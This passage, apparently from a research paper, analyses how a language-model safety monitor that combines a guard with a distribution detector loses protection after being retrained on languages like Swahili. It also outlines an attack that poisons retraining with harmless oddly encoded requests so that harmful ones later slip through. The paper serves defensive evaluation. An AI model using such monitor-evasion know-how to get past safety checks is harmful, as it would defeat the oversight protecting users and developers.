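Retraining makes the detector discount a direction for every input, harmful or harmless. Suppose a harmful request in Swahili gets a guard score of −4 because the guard barely recognises it. At a distance of 72, its combined score is 32 and the monitor flags it. After retraining, the distance is 63, the combined score is 27.5 and the request passes. The monitor would still flag the same request in English, where the guard score is +4. The unchanged recall of 44.8% does not measure this loss, because MOOD has no Swahili set among its unsafe conversations.

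An attacker could weaken the detector in advance by sending many harmless requests in an odd encoding. These would trigger alarms, and reviewers would correctly judge each one harmless. Once the developer had added them to the training data, a harmful request in that encoding would stand out less. Checking the examples doesn't prevent this, because every one of them is harmless.

In the accepted region, the monitor performs roughly like the guard alone. That is no worse than having no detector, and flagging nearly every Swahili conversation would hardly be workable. The remaining protection therefore depends on how well the guard works in the language, and the evidence for less common languages is not encouraging. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages, including Swahili. Nearly half of the guards had an F1 score of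 53.1% or less, where guessing on evenly split data would give about 50%. General-purpose language models did better than the specialised guards.

The gap varies in size. *SEALGuard* (2025) found existing guards less effective against unsafe prompts in nine Southeast Asian languages than in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) looked at models' own safeguards and describes them as slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with protection against jailbreaks the weakest. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's experiment, only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters missed significantly more attacks after translation. The largest loss was 7.4 percentage points, for a 9-billion-parameter guard given requests in Amharic. MOOD's main results come from a guard of the same size.

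A developer who adds a language to the detector's training data could also train the guard on that language. Twenty safe conversations are enough for the detector to accept Swahili, but they contain no examples of harm for the guard to learn from. Azime and colleagues' dataset suggests how much data and human checking the guard's training would take. It contains 948 to 980 training prompts per language, both safe and unsafe, and native speakers checked the labels and translations. The team also generated a larger synthetic set. Guards fine-tuned on these data performed about as well as models up to 30 times their size.
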